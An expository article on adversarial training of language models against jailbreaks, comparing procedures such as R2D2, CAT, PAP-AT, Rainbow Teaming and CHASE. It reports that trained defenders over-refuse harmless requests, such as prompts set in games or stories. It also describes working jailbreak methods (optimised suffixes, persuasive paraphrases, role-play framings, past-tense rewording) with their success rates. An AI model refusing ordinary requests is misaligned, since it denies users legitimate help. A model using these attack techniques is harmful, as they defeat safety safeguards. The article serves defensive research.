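# Adversarial training of language models: how the attacks used in training change the robustness that results

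## Adversarial training and the idea of versions of a treatment

Adversarial training is a family of procedures that attack a machine-learning model during training to make it resistant to attack. An attack algorithm searches for inputs, or changes to the model's internal state, that cause bad behaviour. Training then updates the model's parameters to make that behaviour less likely under the same attack, and the cycle repeats. Researchers developed the method in computer vision to stop tiny changes to an image from changing how a classifier labels it. For large language models, the bad behaviour is usually complying with a harmful request, such as a request for malware.

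Early attempts to apply adversarial training to language models failed. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) credit a benchmark paper, *HarmBench* (2024), with the first procedure that improved robustness to a variety of attacks. Other procedures soon followed, and they differ in almost every detail. One appends strings of odd-looking characters to the prompt, while another leaves the text unchanged and shifts numbers inside the network. Whether adversarial training makes language models robust may therefore depend on the procedure, just as whether surgery prolongs life may depend on the operation or the surgeon. Epidemiologists use the term "versions of a treatment" for interventions that share a name but are carried out differently.

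### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a long vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector at each position in the text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The vectors between input and output are the hidden activations, and the layers that produce them are the hidden layers. At the end the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, written $f_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

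Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a persuasive story about why the user needs the information. Automated searches produce others, which often end in a string of tokens that is meaningless to a human reader. Someone who has the model's weights can also change its embeddings or hidden activations directly, and those changes need not correspond to any text a user could type.

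Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *HarmBench* uses an attack method to write test prompts for each harmful behaviour. The target model completes them by always taking the most probable next token, and a classifier (a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B chat model, except for copyright cases) judges the completions. An attack succeeds if the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, so keylogger code counts even if it is broken. This criterion sensibly separates whether a model complies from how competent it is, since a model that fails to write malware only because it programs badly is not safe in the relevant sense.

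Other groups count successful attacks differently. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on a grader built on GPT-4o in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports an average over five tries with each jailbreak prompt. Readers therefore need to know both the test attack and the judge to interpret an attack success rate (ASR).

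### The min-max objective

Most papers in the field start from one formula. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form, for image classifiers, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), although mathematicians had studied robust optimisation for decades before that. Written as an average over a finite training set, and otherwise close to the notation of Xhonneux and colleagues, it reads:

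$$\min_\theta \;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\; \max_{\delta\in T(x)}\; \ell\big(y,\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which has $|\mathcal{D}|$ examples, and $y$ is the right answer. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and the perturbation set $T(x)$ contains every change the attack may make. For an image, $T(x)$ might contain all changes to the pixel values whose overall size stays below some small $\epsilon$.

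In the formula, the inner attack holds the parameters fixed and searches $T(x)$ for the change that raises the loss most. The outer update then holds that change fixed and moves the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. Training repeats both steps on new examples. Because the model has changed, the old attack may no longer work, and the search has to find another.

For images, the standard inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it computes which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest and moves the input in that direction. If the step leaves $T(x)$, PGD moves the result to the nearest allowed point. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, but Madry and colleagues found that searches from different random starting points often reached solutions of comparable quality. They took this as good evidence that the inner problem was tractable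 in practice.

If the loss in the formula stays low for every $\delta$ in $T(x)$, no attack confined to $T(x)$ succeeds on those examples, whatever algorithm the attacker runs. The formula gives no guarantee about changes outside $T(x)$. Real training also only approximates the maximum, so a weak inner search can miss damaging changes inside $T(x)$, and the model is then never trained on them. Any robustness beyond what the search covered has to be tested by experiment. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) states the expected benefit cautiously, saying that adversarial training strengthens robustness to the types of attack used in training.

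The inner search is much harder for text than for images, because a pixel value can change slightly while a token can only be replaced by another token. Suppose the attacker may append any $m$ tokens to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $m = 20$, there are roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. That is too many to search exhaustively, and the attacker can't change one into another gradually.

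Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), the procedure from *HarmBench*, accepts the discrete problem and searches with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses gradients to guess which token swaps will make a harmful answer more probable. It is slow, so R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and improves them a little at a time. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from Xhonneux and colleagues, changes the perturbation set itself. The attack adds a small vector to the embedding of each prompt token,

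$$E(v_1)+\delta_1;\;\ldots;\;E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

and ordinary gradient steps work again. Latent adversarial training (LAT) goes one stage deeper. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the model as two functions in sequence, one that turns text into hidden activations and one that turns activations into output, and they let the attack alter what passes between the two.

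Experiments are needed to tell whether a defence against shifted embeddings or activations also helps against text that people can type. Many of the perturbed vectors match no token, so the attack used in training covers cases that no user could produce, and it may not cover the ones that users do produce.

### Targeted attacks and the three-part loss

The min-max formula describes an untargeted attack, which pushes the model away from the right answer and toward any wrong one. This makes sense for an image classifier, because if the picture shows a stop sign, every other label is a failure.

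It fits a language model badly. Let the right answer to a harmful request be "Sorry, I can't do that." An untargeted attack succeeds, by its own standard, if that sentence becomes improbable. The model might then produce gibberish, change the subject or refuse in other words, and no harm would follow. Attackers of language models want a particular harmful text. Most training attacks on these models are therefore targeted: they take a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ that someone has fixed in advance and look for the change that makes it most probable,

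$$\delta(x,\hat{y}) = \arg\min_{\delta'\in T(x)} \big[-\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta')\big].$$

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted attack in earlier work on latent adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues grant that this can give a generic kind of robustness, but object that it makes no use of what developers already know about how models fail. Targeted attacks are also limited, because somebody has to choose the harmful answers, and the training then concentrates on those answers and on whatever the model treats as similar to them.

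A targeted attack needs a loss that mentions the target. Xhonneux and colleagues write the loss that they trace to R2D2 in the following way, here with the signs rearranged so that training lowers every term:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;+\;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

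The toward term raises the probability of the refusal $y$ while the attack is in place. The away term lowers the probability of the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ under the same attack. The utility term uses a separate set of harmless conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, with no attack, and rewards the model for answering them normally. Without it, the model could satisfy the other two terms by refusing every prompt, which would give it an ASR of zero but make it useless.

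This objective is only partly the min-max problem from the image literature. In the away term, the attack raises the probability of $\hat{y}$ and the update lowers it. In the toward term, the attack picks $\delta$ to make the harmful answer likely, but the update trains the refusal at that same $\delta$, which need not be the point where the refusal is weakest. Xhonneux and colleagues mention that one could instead attack the refusal directly or compute a separate attack for each term. They left both options for later work, noting that a second attack would require more computation.

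Small differences in the loss can matter a good deal. Let $p$ be the probability of the harmful answer. The away term in *HarmBench* is $-\log(1-p)$, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues minimise $\log p$. Both fall as $p$ falls, but at different rates. At $p = 0.9$ the slope of the HarmBench form is 10 and that of $\log p$ is about 1.1. At $p = 0.01$ the slopes are about 1 and 100. The HarmBench form is therefore steepest when the harmful answer is likely, whereas $\log p$ gets steeper as the answer becomes rarer. It also has no lower bound, which is presumably why Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to prevent over-optimisation. They also tried the HarmBench form in their own set-up and could not find a model that was robust and still useful, though they say they had little computing power for tuning. R2D2 uses the same form under a different attack, so their result applies to the combination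 of loss and attack and does not show that either form is better in general.

Procedures also differ in how they keep the model useful. CAPO, a second procedure from Xhonneux and colleagues, drops the harmless conversations and compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages blanket refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues alternated adversarial steps with ordinary training on harmless chat for Llama 2. For Llama 3, they penalised differences between the original and new models' predictions on such chat, and found that this generally worked better.

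### What the name leaves open

Someone who wants to repeat "adversarial training" from the name alone has to make at least eight decisions.

| Choice | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | What the attack may change | A suffix of tokens (R2D2); the embeddings of the prompt (CAT); hidden activations at four layers (targeted LAT) |
| Search method | How the attack finds a damaging change | GCG (R2D2); signed gradient steps (CAT); PGD (targeted LAT) |
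| Attack budget | How far and how long the attack may go | 5 GCG steps per update on stored prompts (R2D2); 10 steps within a fixed radius (CAT) |
| Attack objective | Whether the attack aims at a given harmful answer | Targeted (R2D2, CAT); untargeted (earlier LAT) |
| Loss | What the update rewards and punishes | $-\log(1-p)$ or $\log p$ as the away term; harmless chat or a penalty on drift for utility |
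| Data | Which requests, refusals and harmful answers appear | HarmBench requests with one fixed refusal (CAT); synthetic requests with model-written refusals (targeted LAT) |
| Starting model | What the procedure modifies | Mistral 7B base (R2D2); instruction-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters (CAT) |
| Weights updated | Which parameters may move | Small added matrices (CAT); all parameters |

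The rows for data and weights describe substantive differences between the treatments. Xhonneux and colleagues used a single sentence as the safe answer to every harmful request. Sheshadri and colleagues had one model write harmful requests, a second write harmful answers and a third write refusals. Training on the single sentence teaches the model one string of words, while training on the generated refusals teaches it a range of them, which might affect how it declines a request it has never seen. CAT uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains small matrices alongside its linear layers. This saves memory but also restricts how the model can change.

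A reader cannot tell how strong an attack a model faced even from a more specific name, such as continuous adversarial training (CAT). The original CAT experiments and ER-CAT, a variant from the 2026 paper on in-context learning theory, both used HarmBench requests for adversarial training and UltraChat conversations for utility. In the original experiments, the radius $\epsilon$ was a fraction of the average size of a model's token embeddings, and it ranged from 0.05 for Llama 2 and Mistral to 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini. In ER-CAT, the radius was fixed at 0.05 for every model.

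Researchers also disagree about which procedures count as adversarial training. Some groups collect jailbreaks once, add them to the training data and fine-tune. Xhonneux and colleagues treat this as data augmentation, separate from their own subject, because the attacks do not adapt as the model changes. Others call it adversarial training. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) uses the term for a two-level procedure that simulates the activations of a jailbroken model and trains against the simulations. Even if each of the eight choices had only two settings, the term would cover 256 procedures, and most of the choices have far more than two.

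### Consistency, versions and treatment-variation irrelevance

Medicine has long had this problem. Suppose a patient can have either an operation or medication. Let $A = 1$ stand for the operation and $A = 0$ for medication, and let $Y = 1$ mean that the patient dies within a year. In causal inference, the potential outcome $Y(1)$ is what would happen to this patient with the operation, and $Y(0)$ is what would happen with medication. The effect of the operation on the patient is the difference between the two. We can observe only one of them, because the patient gets only one treatment.

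Consistency is the assumption that ties potential outcomes to data:

$$Y = Y(a) \quad \text{when} \quad A = a.$$

In words, if the patient had the operation, the outcome we observed is the outcome that would have occurred had someone assigned the operation. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, warn that the equation is less simple than it looks, because it assumes that $Y(1)$ has a single value. Suppose the patient would survive if one surgeon operated and die if another did. Then there are two answers to what would happen with the operation, and $Y(1)$ is not well defined until we specify the surgeon.

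A version of treatment is one particular way of carrying out an intervention that shares its name with other ways. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, an article that had circulated as a working paper in 2011, add the version to the notation. $Y_j(a,k)$ is the outcome for patient $j$ under treatment $a$ in version $k$. With three surgeons, $Y_j(1,1)$, $Y_j(1,2)$ and $Y_j(1,3)$ are the outcomes under each of them. Treatment-variation irrelevance, a term from earlier work by VanderWeele, is the condition that the version makes no difference:

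$$Y_j(a,k) = Y_j(a,k') \quad \text{for every patient } j \text{ and all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a.$$

This condition is strict because it has to hold for each patient. Two surgeons may have the same death rate and still violate it, if different patients would die under each surgeon. The condition also depends on the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a version may be irrelevant to one outcome and relevant to another, so the choice of surgeon might have no effect on survival but a large effect on the scar.

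People often conflate consistency and irrelevance. The statistician Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption" combines both with a further condition, that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines consistency in words that already rule out hidden versions. Keeping the ideas separate is more useful, because consistency can hold when irrelevance fails, as long as it is stated for each version: $Y = Y(a,k)$ when the patient received treatment $a$ in version $k$. That equation can be true even if the surgeons differ enormously. Without irrelevance, though, the label $a$ alone does not determine the patient's outcome. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes the result as comparing different treatments under one label.

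The label can still have an effect, provided one reads it as an average. If chance decides which surgeon a patient gets, the average outcome of the operation is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] = \sum_k P(K=k)\;\mathbb{E}[Y(1,k)],$$

where $P(K=k)$ is the share of patients who go to surgeon $k$. The effect of "the operation" is this average minus the corresponding one for medication. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Say that the three surgeons lose 2%, 5% and 14% of their patients, and that 9% of patients die on medication. In a hospital where each surgeon takes a third of the cases, the operation has a death rate of 7% and beats medication by two percentage points. In a hospital where the third surgeon takes 80% of the cases and the others 10% each, the rate is 11.9%, and the operation is worse than medication by almost three points. The surgeons and the kind of patient are identical in the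 two hospitals.

Both results are correct for the hospital they come from. VanderWeele and Hernán show that under suitable conditions a study can estimate such an average without a record of who operated on whom, because the estimate then refers to the versions as people currently assign them. They add that a sentence like "treatment is on average better than control" remains ambiguous for this reason. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) concludes that the estimate applies elsewhere only in places with the same distribution of versions.

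Two trials may get different results even if they use each version of a treatment in the same proportion, because it can matter which patients get which version. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomised trials with the same kind of patients and the same protocol, which doesn't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, high-risk patients go to experienced surgeons and hardly anyone dies. In the other, surgeons are assigned without regard to risk, and many high-risk patients die after being operated on by beginners.

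It helps, then, to say which average one wants. In *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine*, Béal and Latouche (2020) distinguish the effect of one given version, the effect of the versions as doctors now assign them, and the effect of a mix that the investigator chooses. For the patient in the example, these would be the effects of an operation by surgeon 2, an operation in this hospital, and an operation by a surgeon drawn at random from the three.

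This notation carries over to language models fairly directly. Let the unit $j$ be a starting model, with $A = 1$ if someone trains it adversarially and $A = 0$ if they leave it unchanged. The version $k$ is a full specification of the remaining seven choices in the table, and $Y_j(1,k)$ is the ASR of the finished model under one stated test attack and judge. Treatment-variation irrelevance would then require R2D2 and CAT to produce the same ASR when applied to the same starting model. It might hold for one test attack and fail for another, just as the choice of surgeon might affect only the scar. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce slightly different models. For such cases, Knaeble and colleagues give a formulation that requires only equal distributions of outcomes, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) also allows for consistency in this looser sense.

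Knaeble and colleagues distinguish covariates, which belong to the patient, from versions, which belong to the treatment. A patient's genes are a covariate, for example, and a surgeon's skill is a version. By this distinction the starting model is a covariate, unlike the other seven choices. Published comparisons do not always keep it fixed. R2D2 was trained from the Mistral 7B base model, while Xhonneux and colleagues began every CAT run from a model that had already been instruction-tuned. A difference in ASR between R2D2 and a CAT model could therefore come from the attack used in training or from the starting model.

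Methodologists disagree about whether a causal claim requires treatment-variation irrelevance or whether an average over versions of the treatment is enough. Such an average needs a weight for each version. If the versions are surgeons at a hospital, the weights can be the shares of patients that the referral system sends to each one. Adversarial training has no such system, so averaging its effect across published experiments effectively weights each procedure by how many experiments happened to use it.

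## Training on jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Most users could write jailbreaks in ordinary language, because these attacks require neither the model's weights nor a search program. They are also simple to train on, since a developer can pair each one with a safe answer in the training data. Some developers use jailbreaks that people wrote, while others generate them automatically. PAP-AT uses a language model to write persuasive paraphrases from a fixed list of techniques. Rainbow Teaming runs an automated search for attacks that are both varied and effective, and CHASE trains a second language model to attack the first.

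### Attacks written by people

Some chat models are trained on human-written attacks as part of their ordinary safety training. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, whose training included a dataset of prompts from the AI company Anthropic, which people wrote to draw harmful replies from a model. Meta used the dataset in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns which of two answers people prefer, and the chat model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The chat model therefore learns the kind of reply that raters preferred, rather than one set refusal. That reply may be a refusal, a warning or a safer answer.

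The people who wrote these prompts could change tactics when a model refused, but the finished dataset stayed fixed as Llama 2 learned. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites large-scale experiments by Scale AI in which human-written, multi-turn jailbreaks remained effective. A person can react to each refusal during a conversation, so a model that refuses the stored attacks may still comply with new attacks from the people who wrote them.

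### Persuasive paraphrases

In the persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP) attack, published by Zeng and colleagues in 2024, a language model rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) turns this attack into a training procedure called PAP-AT. The procedure picks strategies at random and has a hosted language model write the paraphrases, which costs less than a dollar per training run. It then trains the target model to answer them with a prepared refusal, using the three-part loss that originated with R2D2.

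Under the min-max objective, the attack would search all rewordings of a request for the one that makes the harmful answer most probable. PAP-AT replaces this search with a random draw. If every strategy is equally likely, the procedure minimises an average (leaving out the utility term):

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y,\hat y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\frac{1}{40}\sum_{s=1}^{40}\;\Big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x_s)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x_s)\Big]$$

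Here $x_s$ is the paraphrase of request $x$ under strategy $s$. The difference matters when a model is vulnerable to only one strategy. If it refuses 39 of the 40 paraphrases and answers the last, that failure has a weight of only 1/40 in the average, but an attacker who tries all the strategies gets the harmful answer every time.

Drawing paraphrases at random keeps training cheap. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Dékány and colleagues put the cost at about $9 and the time at just under three hours on two A100 graphics processors, compared with $192 and 16 hours on eight A100s for R2D2. But the choice of paraphrase does not depend on what the model has already learned to refuse. The trained Zephyr 7B model resisted nearly all persuasive paraphrases, yet GCG suffixes still worked on more than half of the requests.

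### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues search for prompts using MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary computing. It keeps a grid of prompts called the archive. One side lists ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination of category and style.

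At every step, the program takes a random prompt from the archive and picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, once for the risk category and once for the style. The program discards rewrites that stay too close to the original wording. The target model answers the rest, and a judge model compares each answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another. A version of the search that wrote every prompt from scratch did worse.

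After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2 7B chat, even though it had been trained on human-written attacks. The success rate was similar against Llama 3 8B and reached 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The prompts were partly specific to the model under attack. Prompts found by attacking Llama 2 worked 64% of the time on Mistral, but prompts found by attacking Mistral worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2. A training set built by attacking Mistral would therefore contain almost no prompts that still work on Llama 2, even though the search procedure is the same.

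To produce training data, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search against Llama 2 7B chat 15 times, which gave 1,500 prompts. They used 1,200 for training and held back the other 300. The larger Llama 2 70B chat model wrote a refusal for each training prompt, and they used ordinary fine-tuning to train the smaller model to reproduce these refusals. The loss has only a toward term, with no term that pushes the model away from harmful answers and none that trains it on harmless conversations.

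After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) on the held-back prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, with GPT-4 as the judge. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the ASR reached 39%. The held-back prompts came from searches against the original model, so the 0.3% shows that the fine-tuned model resists more attacks of the kind it trained on. The 39% includes attacks developed using the fine-tuned model's responses, so it is the better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. It is still less than half the original rate, and the researchers expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to lower it.

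After fine-tuning, scores on school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point each, and a reward model's helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513. But these tests provide little evidence about over-refusal, the obvious risk of fine-tuning a model only on refusals.

### CHASE

In Rainbow Teaming, the archive improves but the mutator model stays the same. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker itself. The attacker starts as Hermes 4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and is instructed to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its intent. The instructions include no example jailbreaks and no advice on how to get past a refusal. During reinforcement learning (RL), the attacker rewrites each request eight times and becomes more likely to produce the kind of rewrite that scores well.

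The score is a product, $R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$. The bypass score is zero if the target refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing its answer is. The intent score measures whether that answer serves the original request. Because the two are multiplied, the attacker gains little by turning a harmful question into a harmless one that the target will always answer, since the intent score is then close to zero. Under this reward, the attacker converged on fictional and role-play framings, which are also common in human-written jailbreaks.

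The defender started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and was trained in two stages on about 800 rewrites that had succeeded and about 800 plain harmful requests. The first stage was again reinforcement learning. The reward was zero for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more for refusals that explained themselves or pointed to something constructive. This raised the share of rewrites that the model refused from 0% to only 48%, because the method learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, and the answers were usually all refusals or all compliant. In the second stage, the group sampled many of the model's own answers to each rewrite, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on them, together with refusals of plain requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The exact second-stage mix is unclear because the paper describes it both as three equal parts and as one harmful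 example per harmless one, which cannot both be right.

Markasserithodi and colleagues ran the same pipeline on prompts collected from an older attack, PAIR, to test whether the source of the attacks mattered. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, on which a refusal gets 0 and a fully specific, convincing harmful answer gets 1. The table shows their scores averaged over two sets of 100 requests, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench.

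| Test attack | How it works | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model revises its prompt after each failure | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | An attacker model explores several revisions and drops weak ones | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm recombines jailbreak prompts | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | A model paraphrases the request persuasively | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
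| Translation | The request is in a language with little training data | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on CHASE rewrites cut the mean score over all five attacks by 43.2%, and training on PAIR prompts cut it by 28.6%. The difference is much larger when the average excludes PAIR, the attack used to train the second model, with reductions of 50.6% and 8.9%. On PAIR alone, the CHASE-trained model's score fell by 24% and the PAIR-trained model's by 79%. The two models share a starting model, a pipeline and a set of tests, so this is good evidence that the choice of training attack changes which attacks a model resists.

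Half of the data may be flawed, because one appendix lists JailbreakBench among the sources of the attacker's training requests, although the paper uses it elsewhere to test generalisation. The comparison still holds on BeaverTails alone, where the reductions are 42% and 29%. However, the experiment used only one base model and one defender of each kind. The paper also exaggerates its novelty by describing earlier methods as trained and tested on the same attack family. Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT, which trains on shifted embeddings, against other kinds of attack (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR).

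The CHASE defender became considerably less useful to ordinary users. It answered only 44.4% of the 250 requests in XSTest that are harmless but resemble harmful ones. It answered 96% of those about public figures and 76% of those about definitions, but only 8% of those set in harmless games or stories. As a rough comparison, Dékány and colleagues measured 98% on XSTest for the closely related Llama 3 8B before any adversarial training. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 harmless prompts from another collection, Alpaca, but the harmless examples in its training also came from Alpaca. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

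Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals by arguing that fictional framings dominate the jailbreaks in circulation. They concede that the defender reacts to how a user frames a request rather than to what the user wants. They give no XSTest figure for the PAIR-trained defender, so the main comparison is incomplete. A model that refuses more of everything also gets lower attack scores, so some of CHASE's advantage may come from refusing more rather than from recognising attacks better.

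Two further cycles each pitted the attacker against the hardened defender and then hardened the defender again. The mean score across the five test attacks fell from 0.272 after the first cycle to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. The attacker's own ASR rose from 51% to 76%, but its StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22, as it obtained more answers but much vaguer ones. Judged by ASR alone, the defence would appear to be getting worse.

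### Adversarial training or data augmentation

Xhonneux and colleagues class Rainbow Teaming, among other procedures, as data augmentation because such training "does not adapt the model online to worst-case attacks". Dékány and colleagues include it in discrete adversarial training, which they define more broadly as teaching a model to refuse attacks generated before or during training. They list Rainbow Teaming as a static method and R2D2 as a dynamic one.

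The narrower definition requires attacks to be both online, meaning made during training, and worst-case, meaning found by searching for the most damaging ones. A procedure can meet one requirement without the other. Rainbow Teaming searches hard for attacks but finishes before training starts, while PAP-AT could draw a new paraphrase at every training step without looking for the most damaging one. The main CHASE defender also trained on a finished set of rewrites, which the attacker had developed against the original model, so by the standard of Xhonneux and colleagues that is data augmentation as well. Only the second and third cycles used attacks made for an already hardened defender, and even those attacks stayed fixed within each cycle.

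How often the attacks change clearly matters. CHASE shows a gap similar to the one between 0.3% and 39% in Rainbow Teaming. Stored PAIR prompts, written for other models, never succeeded against the CHASE defender on JailbreakBench. When PAIR ran live and revised its prompts against that defender, the defender refused only 11% of the time. Dékány and colleagues also got weaker robustness when they generated all of MixAT's training attacks in advance. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in frontier models. A tree search that adapts to the model's replies succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts, and fixed templates did worst of the attack families tested.

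How to use the word is still unsettled. Attacks can adapt to the model to different degrees, since they can change at every update, between rounds of training or never. The wider usage is therefore more practical, provided that researchers also report how often they renewed the attacks and against which model.

### The past-tense gap

Training a model to refuse particular wordings of harmful requests relies on the model refusing other wordings too. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that rewording requests as questions about how people did such things in the past could defeat the models of the time. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests, tried 20 rewordings of each on every target model, and counted one harmful answer as success. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1%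 for direct requests to 88%. A single rewording was enough 57% of the time. Questions about the future worked less well, succeeding for 61% of requests within 20 attempts. They suggest that training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about history as harmless.

R2D2 did no better, although it had been adversarially trained on GCG suffixes. Its ASR rose from 23% to 98%, so training against suffixes gave little protection from a change of tense. The experiment doesn't show whether that training made R2D2 weaker, because it did not include the same model without it. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed something similar when chatting with R2D2 and their own models. The models refused commands, including harmless ones, but complied with the same requests phrased as polite questions. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, so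 the models had apparently learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content.

Training a model on the wording its earlier training lacked makes it resist attacks that use that wording, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested it on 50 other requests. When the rewordings made up 2% of the data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack success rate was zero and the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61%.

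Later work on judging gives reason for caution about the size of the 2024 effect. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the success rate was 65% instead of 88% for GPT-4o, and 56% instead of 98% for R2D2. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, used GPT-4o mini to run the past-tense paper's judging method and compared the results with human labels for 330 answers to various jailbreaks. Only 39.9% of the answers that the method marked as successes fully answered the harmful question. That figure can't be used to correct the original results, because the original judge was a stronger model and the 330 answers excluded plain refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could also reverse the ranking of two attacks.

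The gap has narrowed in some newer models but has not closed. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks in general succeed less often against newer Llama and GPT models, while *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that the past tense still weakens refusals and extends the finding to models that handle images. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) has the most direct test, on reasoning models that had lost much of their safety after training on harmless problems. Fine-tuning one of them, s1.1-7B, on a small set of plain harmful requests, each paired with reasoning about why to refuse, cut the attack success rate of direct requests from 80.2% to 4.9%. The rate for past-tense requests, which were not in the training data, fell from 88.6% to 16.8%. Refusal carried over to the new tense quite well, but past-tense requests still succeeded more than three times as often as direct ones.

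After the same training, a Llama-based model had an attack success rate of 24.6% on WildJailbreak, which covers thousands of jailbreak tactics. Training on the full set of plain requests, about twenty times as many examples, lowered the rate only to 21.4%. *Self-Jailbreaking* concludes that safety training of this kind needs to include adversarial prompts.

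## Training on machine-optimised suffixes

A search program can find jailbreaks that no person would think of, because it tries strings of tokens and keeps any that make a harmful answer more probable. According to *HarmBench*, Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that these searches took too much compute to fit easily into fine-tuning, so they trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts instead, with negative results. R2D2 later brought the search into the training loop by spreading it over the whole run.

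### Searching for a suffix

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in roughly this form:

$$\min_{s\,\in\,[V]^m}\; -\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x\oplus s)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, $s$ is a suffix of $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $[V]$, and $\oplus$ joins the two. The target $\hat y$ is usually only the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is a guide", because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

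Finding the best suffix is difficult because there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and the effect of each token depends on the others. Changing the third token, for example, may change which seventh token works best, so the attacker has to search over combinations. If each token had a separate effect, the attacker could find the best token for each position in turn, which would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 trials, a large but feasible number.

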